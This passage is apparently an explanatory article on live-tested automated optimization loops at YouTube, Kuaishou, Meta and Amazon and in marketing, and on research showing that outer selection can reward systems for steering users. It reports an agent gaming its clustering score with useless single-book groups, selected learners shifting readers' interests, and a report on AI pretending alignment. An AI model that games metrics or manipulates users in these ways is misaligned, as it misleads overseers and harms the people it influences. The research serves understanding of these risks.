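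Engineers' only remaining routine tasks are to give the offline agent an initial research idea and to review the results the online agent collected. In between, software decides which versions of the recommender viewers get.

Other companies also keep people involved. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system for a platform called DASHEN in which engineers still choose the candidates for live tests, and human reviewers decide whether a winner goes to all users. *MLE Agents* (2026) reports a live gain of 0.23% in search volume from a system in which people kept control of the objective, the final review and the online experiment. The Chinese short-video company Kuaishou has gone further in YouTube's direction. *AgentX* (2026) describes a development system there that uses live test results as feedback.

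### Gains of a few hundredths of a percent

The table lists the changes Wang and colleagues report, with 95% confidence intervals. A "surface" is a part of the site with its own recommender. The first seven rows cover one main surface, and the last two cover a different one.

| Part changed | Change | Site-wide metric | Surface's own metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Switch from Adagrad to RMSprop | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
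| Optimizer | Training four times faster | −0.01% (−0.05 to 0.03) | +0.06% (−0.02 to 0.13) |
| Optimizer | Training twice as fast again | +0.01% (−0.03 to 0.05) | +0.09% (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Architecture | New gate on the network's inputs | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| Architecture | Refined version of the gate | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| Reward | New signal of active engagement | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
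| Reward | Four settings retuned | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| Optimizer, second surface | Switch to FTRL | +0.03% (0.01 to 0.05) | +0.16% (0.06 to 0.26) |
| Architecture, second surface | "Wide & Deep" network | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

Eight of the nine changes clearly raised the surface's own metric, and six clearly raised the site-wide one. The refined gate shows why YouTube tracks both. It raised its own surface's metric by 0.12% with no sign of a site-wide gain, as would happen if it had drawn some viewing away from other pages. The two changes that sped up training together made it eight times faster, which was useful even without better metrics.

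These gains are small but respectable for a system engineers have tuned for years. Wang and colleagues compared them with every launch on the main surface over the previous six months. On average, the loop's changes beat 64% of the launches engineers had produced by hand when measured by the site-wide metric, and 73% when measured by the surface's own metric.

That comparison includes only the winning experiments from each side, and the loop had many more attempts. Engineers ran roughly one to ten experiments a week and spent hours on each. The loop ran on the order of a hundred a week with no engineering time per experiment, and its language models cost about $20,000 over six months. A team that ships the best of a hundred attempts should beat a team that ships the best of ten, even if its ideas are no better.

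Testing more candidates also makes a large gain by luck more likely. The first interval in the table implies a standard error of about 0.015%. If the loop tested a hundred candidates with no real effect at that precision, the luckiest would appear to gain about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.04%. The switch to RMSprop gained about four standard errors, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it, though its true effect may well be smaller than 0.06%. Wang and colleagues do not report how many live candidates competed for each launch, which is needed to correct the figures.

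### Rewriting the reward

YouTube's loop edits the recommender's optimizer and architecture, which affect how well it learns, and also its reward, which determines what it learns to maximize.

The reward persona first queries viewing logs for patterns. One hypothesis is that people spend longer watching videos that viewers share. The persona then writes a new reward formula, has a network trained on it and checks the network's predictions against the long-watch measure. The production formula was (*A* + *B*) × *C*, where the letters stand for undisclosed signals. The persona's most successful version multiplied this by a new factor indicating whether the viewer was actively engaging with the site. Wang and colleagues say that engineers have around a hundred signals and combinations to consider and often spend months on unpromising ones.

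People at YouTube still choose the north star metrics and the guardrails, as AlphaEvolve's users choose their evaluator, but the loop rewrites the reward that another learning system optimizes on every visit. If a new reward harms viewers in a way that none of the listed metrics detects during the trial, nothing in the loop will count that harm against it. The screening doesn't remove this risk, because the logs describe people whom earlier recommendations had already influenced.

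The last change to the reward was not screened offline because no offline measure was available. Engineers had spent several months trying to tune four numerical settings in the formula without finding values that improved both the site-wide metric and the surface's own metric. The online agent chose values, tested them on viewers and used the results to choose the next ones. Within two weeks, it found a combination that improved both metrics. The gain on the surface's own metric was about five standard errors, the strongest of the seven results on the main surface apart from the new engagement signal.

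Viewers were the only evaluator here, so by the causal test the loop adapts to its influence on them. The task was also about as narrow as possible, since the loop could adjust only four numbers in a formula that people had approved.

### How many viewers a trial needs

The intervals allow a rough estimate of exposure (how many people a live trial reaches and for how long). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. The RMSprop interval extends 0.03% either way, so its standard error is about 0.015%.

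Suppose the trial compared two groups of *n* viewers, one with the old recommender and one with the new. If the metric has mean *m* and standard deviation *s* across viewers, the standard error of the difference, as a fraction of the mean, is

(*s*/*m*) × √(2/*n*).

If the standard deviation equals the mean, then √(2/*n*) must be 0.00015, which gives *n* = 2/0.00015² ≈ 89 million. The candidate group and the control group would each need that many viewers.

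Wang and colleagues give no traffic figures, and the true number could be very different. Viewing habits are uneven, and if the standard deviation were twice the mean, each group would need 356 million people. Analysts can lower the requirement by adjusting each viewer's result for that person's behaviour before the trial. If earlier and later behaviour have a correlation of 0.8, this cuts the variance by 64% and the requirement from 89 million to 32 million.

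Testing a hundred candidates a week on separate groups of roughly 89 million viewers would take about 8.9 billion people, more than there are in the world. So most of the hundred weekly experiments must stop at the offline stage, or the trials must overlap or accept less precision. Smaller gains also need larger trials, because halving the width of an interval takes four times as many viewers. A loop that improves a mature product therefore has to include more people in its trials for each further gain.

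*A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Kuaishou's loops, in which an agent designs strategies for recommending products in short videos. Human experts can block a strategy that threatens the platform's systems, but they do not edit it or judge whether it will improve business results. Each round ran on 10% of production traffic, with a control group of the same size, and the agent completed five rounds in eight days.

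The early rounds may have reduced sales through live streams, a guardrail metric. Among the people exposed, these sales fell by an estimated 1.2% in the first round and 1.1% in the second, but both intervals just include zero, so chance could explain either drop. By the fifth round, the estimate for live streams was positive, and the main sales metric had risen by 4.8% (2.4 to 7.3). Human experts had raised the same metric by 2.7% (−0.2 to 5.6) after ten rounds in 14 days. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agent did better. It was quicker, but the two intervals overlap too much to establish how much more it raised sales.

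Their agent scores each strategy by adding up the gains on core metrics and subtracting a penalty for any guardrail metric that fell. It can calculate that penalty only after a tenth of the platform's traffic has been through the trial.

### Why a live trial is more than a measurement

A live trial produces information, but it also leads to sales, lost sales, good evenings and wasted ones. The bandit problem gives a way to quantify these effects.

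Suppose the shop knows that its plain checkout page makes 40 sales per 1,000 visitors. From experience, it gives a newly generated page one chance in four of making 50 and three chances in four of making only 32. It tries the new page on 10,000 visitors, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. If the page is good, the trial itself brings in 100 extra sales. If it is bad, the trial loses 80. The average effect of running the trial is

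¼ × 100 − ¾ × 80 = −35 sales.

This is the exploration cost, which is what the shop gives up by trying something instead of staying with the best known option. In return, the shop learns whether to switch. For every 1,000 later visitors, a good page makes ten more sales, while a bad page loses no further sales because the shop drops it. With *N* thousand visitors still to come, the information is worth ¼ × 10 × *N* = 2.5*N* sales on average, so the trial is expected to gain more sales than it loses if *N* is more than 14. With 100,000 visitors to come, the shop expects to end up 215 sales ahead. If the page is for a weekend promotion with only 10,000 visitors left, the shop expects to end up 10 sales behind.

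A search that only ranks candidates would run the trial in both cases, because its score doesn't count the 35 lost sales. It would also keep running such trials no matter how many it had already run. A hundred of them would expose a million visitors to candidate pages and lose 3,500 sales on average, and the shop would keep only one page.

A trial can also increase sales on average. If new pages had an even chance of being good, the average effect would be ½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = +10 sales. The shop would then benefit from running the trial even if nobody recorded the result, so the trial would be more than a measurement.

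YouTube's outer equation defines the goal as finding the best final configuration and doesn't count losses from the ones viewers try along the way, so in Demski's terms it describes selection. In practice, offline screening, the limit of *K* candidates and the cleanup phase all reduce the time viewers spend with poor versions, and Wang and colleagues describe live traffic as expensive. The potential losses are still large. If a candidate lowers a metric by 0.1% for 89 million people, YouTube loses as much as if 89,000 average viewers had stayed away for the length of the trial.

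Meta has built a loop whose objective does include the cost. Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, describe an agent that reconfigures a live recommender every three days. On one video service it decides how many candidate videos each of several sources may supply, within a fixed total. If *J*ₜ measures engagement in cycle *t*, the agent's task is to minimize the sum over all cycles of

*J*ₜ(best possible configuration) − *J*ₜ(configuration chosen),

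while keeping every cycle within its operating budget. There is no final answer to return, because the best configuration moves as videos and habits change. Every three-day cycle counts, including those spent learning, and this makes it a control problem in Demski's sense.

The first round produced a small gain in watch time and no significant change in the number of sessions. In the second, the agent shifted resources more aggressively, overcorrected and produced no measurable gain. After several more cycles, it settled on a configuration that raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% in a test on millions of users. YouTube's equation would assign no loss to the second round, whereas Meta's counts it as three days of lost engagement.

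Counting losses during trials makes a loop better for the people in them, at least as far as the metric reflects their interests. It also makes the loop less like a search that returns an answer. Meta's agent applies each configuration directly to the live service under human supervision, and Azhar and colleagues expect automatic guardrails to replace that supervision as confidence grows.

### Autoresearch

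All of these systems belong to companies with very large audiences and their own testing platforms. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, popularized the idea outside these companies by releasing autoresearch, a much simpler loop in a 630-line script.

VentureBeat describes a setup in which an AI coding agent receives the training script of a small language model. The agent forms a hypothesis, edits the script, trains the model for about five minutes and tests how well it predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it restores the old version and tries something else. This is program search that keeps only one current version of the program, whereas AlphaEvolve keeps a large database of programs. One overnight run of 126 experiments lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day run, the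 agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that also worked on a larger model. Together, those changes cut the larger model's time on a standard training task from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automated model tuning that large companies have used for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker because they could not write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments as a language model can. He also said that a swarm of agents could apply the method to "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", or to one with a proxy that is more efficient to evaluate. Many marketers took this as an invitation to try the method on their own metrics.

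In the first commercial uses, the search affected nothing outside the computer. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried autoresearch overnight on a model trained with internal company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's book recommendation team used the method for twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments. One of the team's two systems learned which books to suggest next. Its score was how often a customer's actual next purchase appeared among six suggestions, and it rose from 3.79% for the hand-tuned version to 6.90% at its peak. The purchases came from existing records, and no customer saw a candidate's suggestions during the search.

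Amazon's other system sorted books into nested groups and scored them on how similar the books in each group were. The agent raised the score by making groups ever finer, until many of the deeper groups held a single book and were useless for browsing. Engineers had to limit the number of levels and add a measure of usability. Chandran and colleagues say they have not yet checked either system's score against customer outcomes. Live pilots are under way.

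### Autoresearch in marketing

The marketing version replaces the training script with a landing page, an advertisement or a sales email. Eric Siu, founder of the advertising agency Single Grain, proposed that the agent change one element, such as the subject line, and send out the new version. The agent would then measure the rate of positive replies and keep or discard the change. Siu wrote that most marketing teams run about 30 experiments a year and that the next generation will run more than 36,500.

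That forecast looks doubtful for most firms because the experiments would require so many emails. Suppose 3% of people answer a sales email and the agent is trying to detect a rise to 4%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level, each version needs about 5,300 recipients. At a hundred experiments a day, or 36,500 a year, comparing two versions each time would take about 390 million emails a year. Even if the agent looked only for changes that doubled the reply rate, it would need more than 50 million. A hundred a day is close to the overnight pace of Karpathy's five-minute training runs, but customers take longer to reply, and a company can run out of prospects.

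Companies that sell tools for such loops make larger claims. MindStudio describes a loop that sends five to ten subject lines per cycle to matched groups of prospects and builds the next round from the winners. It says teams often see reply rates rise from 2–4% to 8–12% within six weeks. This figure is promotional and the teams are unnamed, so it is weak evidence that anyone has achieved such a rise.

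Much of what marketers call autoresearch is never tested on customers. The guide *How to Apply Karpathy's AutoResearch to Marketing* recommends that an AI model score each draft against a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Such a loop can run about a hundred experiments overnight for about $15. The guide concedes that one AI's judgement of another's work does not predict what real customers will do, and it recommends the method only for filtering out poor drafts before a proper trial. The loop exposes no customers to weak drafts, but it optimizes for the judge's scores. Agent Analytics, another vendor, promotes a hybrid: five internal rounds produce two versions of a page, a person reviews them, and a live experiment supplies evidence for the next five rounds.

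Documented live use is rarer. One example is *Building a fully automated political ads agency* (Bohrnsen, 2026), which reports results from four advertising agencies staffed entirely by AI models. Each agency was built on a different developer's model and had $100 a week to win subscribers for Free Systems, a newsletter on AI and politics. Within an agency, one model acted as the boss, and others checked the concepts, drew the advertisements, criticized them and analysed the results. The advertisements ran on Instagram, and the agencies used each week's figures to plan the next week. The set-up differs from Karpathy's script, but it has the same cycle of proposing, testing and building on what worked.

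In the first week, all four agencies split their money roughly evenly among three advertisements. The agency running on Anthropic's Fable model said this was to learn as much as possible in the first cycle, which is exploration in the bandit sense. After four weeks, the agencies were bringing in nearly three times as many subscribers as in the first week, at less than half the cost per subscriber. The whole experiment gained just over a hundred subscribers, so the weekly numbers are small. Bohrnsen also dropped the weakest agency after two weeks, which may explain some of the fall in average cost.

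The trials were expensive for what they brought in. Bohrnsen had told the agencies that a new subscriber was worth about $1. If the agencies spent their full budgets, the experiment cost $1,400, or nearly $14 per subscriber. People saw the advertisements more than 27,000 times. Meta, which owns Instagram, barred 8 of the 79 advertisements for breaking its rules.

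## How repeated selection can reward changing the world

A news recommender that is scored on predicting clicks can improve by learning more about its readers, or by changing who its readers are and what they like so that they are easier to predict. Many learning methods never find the second way because they treat the data as fixed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that adding a layer of selection on top of such a method can find it, even if the metric stays the same. YouTube's loop has such a layer, as does any program search that scores learning systems by live results. The 2020 paper grew out of a workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*.

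### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives, such as when a crash-prediction program trained in summer is used on snowy roads. Krueger and colleagues call the shift auto-induced if the system's own behaviour caused it. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm changes its own future data by making collisions rarer. An example of a harmful shift involves a medical model which learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. Their risk was low because doctors had treated them aggressively. If a hospital had relied on the model and treated them less aggressively, their risk would have risen and the prediction would have become false.

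An auto-induced shift can change who the system deals with (covariate shift) or how the same people respond (concept shift). A countdown timer on a checkout page causes covariate shift if it drives cautious shoppers away, and concept shift if the remaining shoppers learn to ignore it.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three questions about any such behaviour:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the score.
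- It is revealed to a learner if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
- A learner pursues the incentive if it does in fact behave that way.

Suppose some of a news site's readers are much harder to predict than others. This creates an incentive to drive them away. An algorithm that learns from each click separately can't detect the incentive, because it gets no information about how its choices affect who comes back. A second process that compares several recommenders after a month does get this information, so it may detect the incentive. Even then, the system may not act on it, perhaps because working out which articles drive those readers away is too difficult.

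Under the causal definition, a system counts as an agent if it would adapt to its actions having different effects. Krueger and colleagues ask which effects a particular learning procedure would come to exploit. This is hard to establish by watching a large system, which may behave well only because it has had too little training to learn to exploit them. They therefore built two environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

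Hiding an incentive does not forbid the behaviour it rewards, so the behaviour can still happen by accident. Hiding the incentive also gives the system no reason to keep people's preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues often see this as an advantage, since people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

### The prediction test

In the first test, a learner forecasts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers have an average of zero, and the second always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² in a noisy state and zero variance in a quiet state. If the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the next step will be quiet.

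The intended answer is to forecast zero for both, which leaves the environment noisy. The expected error per step is then

σ² + 1.

A learner that always forecasts zero for the first number and just above 0.5 for the second has an expected error of

0 + 1 + 0.5² = 1.25.

The false forecast adds 0.25 to the current error and removes σ² from the next step's error, so it lowers the long-run average error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, the average error falls from 2 to 1.25.

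Gradient descent, the standard method of training, doesn't find this. It adjusts each forecast to reduce the error on the current step, when the state is already fixed. A forecast of 0.6 for the second number only adds error to that step, so training moves it back towards zero. The benefit comes one step later, as a smaller error on the other number, and the calculation doesn't link it to the forecast that caused it.

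Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which selects among learners while they continue to train. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every *T* training steps, it scores them, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The score was the loss on the last of the *T* steps. A learner whose forecast exceeded 0.5 one step earlier has an expected loss of about 1.25 on that last step, compared with σ² + 1 for an honest learner. If σ² is large enough, the learner with the false forecast is more likely to be copied, and its copies inherit that forecast.

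Learners trained by gradient descent alone passed the test, but learners also trained with the outer loop and a large population often failed it, even though the loss function was the same.

### A game against one's past self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives the reward for each step.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
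|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1, whatever the previous move was. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. A learner that values the next reward at a fraction γ of the current one should cooperate only if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learner should defect.

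In this game, defection is the desired behavior. Cooperating represents giving up some reward now to improve one's future circumstances, which is how a system would exploit a shift in its data. A system that ignores the future gains nothing from changing its future data, so making learners short-sighted looks like a reliable way to hide the incentive.

Each learner had one adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. The inner loop trained it with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely when good rewards follow them. When future rewards have no weight, REINFORCE compares the two columns of the table and makes defection more likely.

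Selection compares whole learners instead of single moves. If a learner cooperates with probability *p* at every step, its average reward is

*p* − *p*/2 − 1/2 = (*p* − 1)/2.

The first term comes from having cooperated on the previous step, and the second is the reward lost by cooperating now. The average rises with *p*, so an outer loop that copies high scorers tends to copy cooperators, while the inner loop trains every copy to defect more often.

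Whether the inner or outer loop has more influence depends on how often the outer loop acts and which learners it can choose from. Krueger and colleagues found more cooperation when the intervals between selections were shorter, which gives the inner loop less time to undo each round. They also tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found more cooperation in larger ones. Large populations are more likely to include a rare learner that does unusually well by cooperating. With their random starting values, about 1.4% of learners begin by cooperating at least 90% of the time. A population of 10 has about a 13% chance of containing such a learner, while a population of 1,000 contains about 14 on average.

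They checked for accidental causes by varying how cooperating affected the immediate reward. A short-sighted learner is indifferent when cooperating leaves that reward unchanged, and should cooperate when doing so increases it. These versions were baselines that helped separate a real bias towards the future from randomness or poor training.

### Failures when selection sees a single step

Cooperation also appeared when *T* was 1 and the outer loop selected after every step, using only that step's reward, so it does not require the outer loop to look further ahead than the inner one. Krueger and colleagues traced how this can happen in an example with no inner loop, where five learners all cooperate until one, A, switches to defection. The first two rows of the table follow their account, and the rest apply the same rules.

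| Step | Defectors' rewards | Cooperators' rewards | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 1/2 | 0 | Copies A over a cooperator, B |
| 2 | A: −1/2, B: 1/2 | 0 | Copies B over A, which changes nothing |
| 3 | A: −1/2, B: −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over A |
| 4 | B: −1/2 | A: −1, others: 0 | Copies a cooperator over A, which changes nothing |
| 5 | B: −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over B |

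Defection earns a bonus once, when it follows cooperation, and a penalty from then on. No defectors are left by the end of the fifth step.

Krueger and colleagues proposed two mechanisms, in which an outer loop can either optimize over a longer period or pick up a correlation between a learner's current policy and its state. A learner that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so it tends to be in the better row of the reward table.

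A short formula makes the second mechanism precise. Let *r* be the probability that a cooperative move follows cooperation, minus the probability that a defecting move does. The average reward recorded for cooperating then exceeds the one recorded for defecting by

*r* − 1/2.

Cooperation looks better by 1/2 when every learner sticks to one move (*r* = 1), and defection looks better by 1/2 when the previous move is unrelated to the current one (*r* = 0). A selection process that records only single-step rewards can therefore favour cooperation without calculating anything about the future.

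To test the explanations, Krueger and colleagues looked for algorithms with only one of the two properties. For the longer period, they replaced the outer loop with one that used REINFORCE to maximize the total reward over the last *T* steps. Cooperation appeared only when *T* was greater than 1. Simple arithmetic shows why length matters. Over a period of *T* steps, steady cooperation pays the cost *T* times and collects the benefit *T* − 1 times within the period, so compared with steady defection it gains

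(*T* − 1) − *T*/2 = *T*/2 − 1.

This is a loss for one step, zero for two and a gain from three onwards.

To examine the correlation, they removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. The learner ignored future rewards and chose at random a tenth of the time. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time. An occasional defection after a stretch of cooperation earned 1/2 and raised the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate was higher, the learner defected repeatedly, earning −1/2 each time, until it went back to cooperating. Both estimates stayed near −0.07, and the pattern persisted in some runs of 50,000 steps.

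To get the Q-learning result, the researchers gave the learner one invented memory of a bad defection and started the game from a cooperative move. Without this setup, the learner always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the correlation can be enough to cause a failure, but not that ordinary Q-learning often fails.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. A learner that cooperates still gives up 1/2, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. That raises a competitor's score and makes the cooperator less likely to be copied. In the formula, swapping pushes *r* towards zero.

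In both unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop. It also stopped Q-learning from ever settling on mostly cooperating. The exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. One possible reason is that copying soon makes the members of a small population alike, so a cooperator often inherits its environment from another cooperator.

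The method assumes that the copies do not influence one another. It also needs the copies to be similar enough that the same behaviour suits them all. A simulated news site did not meet this similarity condition.

### A simulated news site

The simulation had ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, it drew a reader, the recommender put one type of article at the top, and the reader clicked on something. Seeing an article always increased that type of reader's interest in the topic, a rule modelled on the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem more believable. Readers' loyalty to the site rose or fell with their interest in the top article, so those who disliked what they saw visited less often.

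The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 learners with an outer loop to 20 without, in 20 trials with matched random seeds. Every ten steps, the outer loop replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate. The score did not include readers' interests or who visited the site.

With selection, accuracy rose faster. The mix of readers and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader typically made up almost the whole audience.

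A more accurate recommender might cause more shift simply because it is more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. The selected learners caused more shift than the others only when accuracy was above 60%, and caused less when it was below. The researchers concluded that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection had revealed.

This evidence is weaker than the unit tests. Readers changed in every run because the researchers built the simulation that way, so the finding is only about how much selection added to that change. The pattern also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of readers and on the audience changing faster than individual interests. Most importantly, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift here, whereas in the unit tests it removed the effect, which helped confirm the explanation. Krueger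 and colleagues think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the site become too different, so a recommender adapted to one audience is wrong for the next. Their explanation is reasonable, but the simulation still lacks the check that made the unit tests convincing.

### Retraining and live selection

A separate line of theory describes what selection can gain when it uses results from after deployment. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied predictions that influence the outcome they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

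Let θ stand for a model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying it. If ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the model's loss on a data point *Z*, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

The theory has two notions of a good model. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces:

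θ_PS = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ_PS).

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PO = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

The formulas differ only in the data used to score the models. The first uses the same fixed data for every model, while the second uses the data each model would itself produce. Ordinary retraining, which fits each new model to data gathered under the previous one, can settle only at a stable model.

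Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which translates easily into a video service with two types of viewer. Viewers of the first type finish a video with probability 1/2 + μ + εθ, and the service forecasts 1/2 + θ. Here μ is a real difference between the types, and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences viewers, perhaps because the service promotes videos it expects them to finish. For the second type, the signs are reversed. With squared error, the two solutions are

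θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε) and θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. When a service starts with a forecast of 50%, the share of the first type that finishes is 70%. Retraining moves the forecast to 70%, which raises that share to 74%. The next forecast of 74% raises it to 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. The average squared error is then 0.1875.

Now suppose the service tries rival forecasts on separate groups of viewers and scores each on its own group. A forecast of 80% leads 76% of viewers to finish. Although this forecast is too high, its error of 0.184 is lower than the accurate forecast's. The best forecast is 83.3%, which leads 76.7% to finish and has an error of 0.1833. Selection on live results favours a forecast that is too high because it makes viewers more predictable.

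Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, split the performative risk into two parts to show where such gains come from. If φ is the model now in use,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))].

The first part is the new model's loss on present data, and reducing it is learning. The part in brackets, called steering, is the change in loss that comes from moving the data. On the data produced by the 75% forecast, the 83.3% forecast has an error of 0.1944, about 0.007 worse than the 75% forecast. Steering then lowers the error by 0.011, so the exaggerated forecast has the lower error overall.

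Offline scoring measures only the first part, while a live trial measures the sum. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) similarly distinguishes training on historical data from choosing a model through randomized experiments or A/B tests, and argues that the distinction also applies to objectives other than accuracy. A program search with live trials can therefore gain from steering even if its designers only wanted a more faithful measurement.

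Retraining can also change people a great deal before it reaches a stable model, and it may never reach one. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A stable model can also be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data they produce never challenge them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that a stable model can have the highest possible performative risk. For example, if the chance of an event always equals the published forecast, every forecast is accurate, but a forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, while one of 99% has an error of about 0.01.

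### How much there is to gain from steering

How much selection can gain by changing the world depends on how strongly people respond. Perdomo and colleagues call *D* ε-sensitive if moving the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. Retraining converges to a single stable model if ε is less than γ/β, where γ (here not the weight on future rewards) measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and β measures how smoothly it changes. Every stable model lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* limits how fast the loss can change with the data, so live selection and retraining produce nearly the same model when people hardly react.

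Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change that any action available to it could make to people's data. They prove that this power limits how much a firm can gain by choosing models by their results after deployment. In their simple market model, a monopoly that can personalize its decisions has the most power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none. By this reasoning, a small online shop has less to gain from steering its customers than a dominant video platform, even if both run the same search code.

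The original theory assumes that the data depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Trials with carry-over break this assumption, as do both unit tests, where the last move sets the next state. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) lets the data depend on earlier models too, for instance because some groups take longer than others to learn about a new lending rule. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on the history of deployed models.

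An A/B test measures only part of a candidate's effect on viewers. If a candidate changes viewers in its own group during the trial, its score includes the change. If the change spreads to everybody, both groups gain equally and the comparison doesn't detect it. If the change comes after the trial, it counts toward a later candidate's score. The incentive to change viewers is strongest when the effects quickly raise the score of the candidate that caused them.

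### Short-sightedness as a safeguard

Later work has mostly extended the argument instead of repeating the experiments. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined how a system's planning horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward, affects its incentive to influence people. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and reduces the incentive for influence whose benefits come late. But it can leave out long-term costs. For example, clickbait gets an immediate click but later loses the reader's trust, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. Changing the horizon therefore cannot remove every incentive to influence people.

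They also showed that a system can look short-sighted without being so. In 2016, YouTube chose each video according to how much viewing it expected in the rest of the session. The system made one choice at a time, but the number it maximized already depended on later events. Likewise, in the game, cooperating lowers the present reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. If the score for a move were the sum of those two rewards, even a learner that gave no weight to the future would cooperate.

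Carroll and colleagues analysed a cycle in which a company deploys such a system, records the long-term results, retrains its predictor and deploys again. They showed that if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle converges to the same policy as reinforcement learning aimed openly at the long-term metric. The system's horizon is best thought of as the longest one in its metrics. They add that good long-term predictions are hard to obtain, that real audiences keep changing for other reasons, and that nobody has yet studied how much these complications weaken the effect.

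*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might pretend to be aligned during training, describes a purer case of outer selection. In its example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, learning as they go, and the developers keep whichever does best in the final game. This rewards anything an agent did in earlier games that helped it in the last one, even if each learning update was based on a single game. The report cautions that, depending on the details, such an outer loop may exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent.

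Some designs rely on a short horizon for safety. *MONA* (2025) trains agents on immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful a step will be later, and deliberately leaves out feedback from what happens in the world. If a company ran many such agents and kept the ones with the best long-term results, its selection would reintroduce that feedback.

### From toy environments to evolving code

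Krueger and colleagues call their news simulation an "extremely crude representation of reality", and neither it nor the unit tests involve a search over programs. The experiments show that adding selection can reveal an incentive without any change to the metric. They do not show how often a real product could improve its metric by changing its users, or whether a search would find a way to do so.

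In the unit tests, one or two numbers described a learner's whole behaviour, so random variation could easily produce a cooperator. A program that changes its customers to its own advantage might need several lines of code to work together, and random edits would rarely produce them. But a language model trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to discounts, deadlines and flattery could write such a program in one attempt. The experiments contain nothing comparable, so they could overstate or understate the risk.

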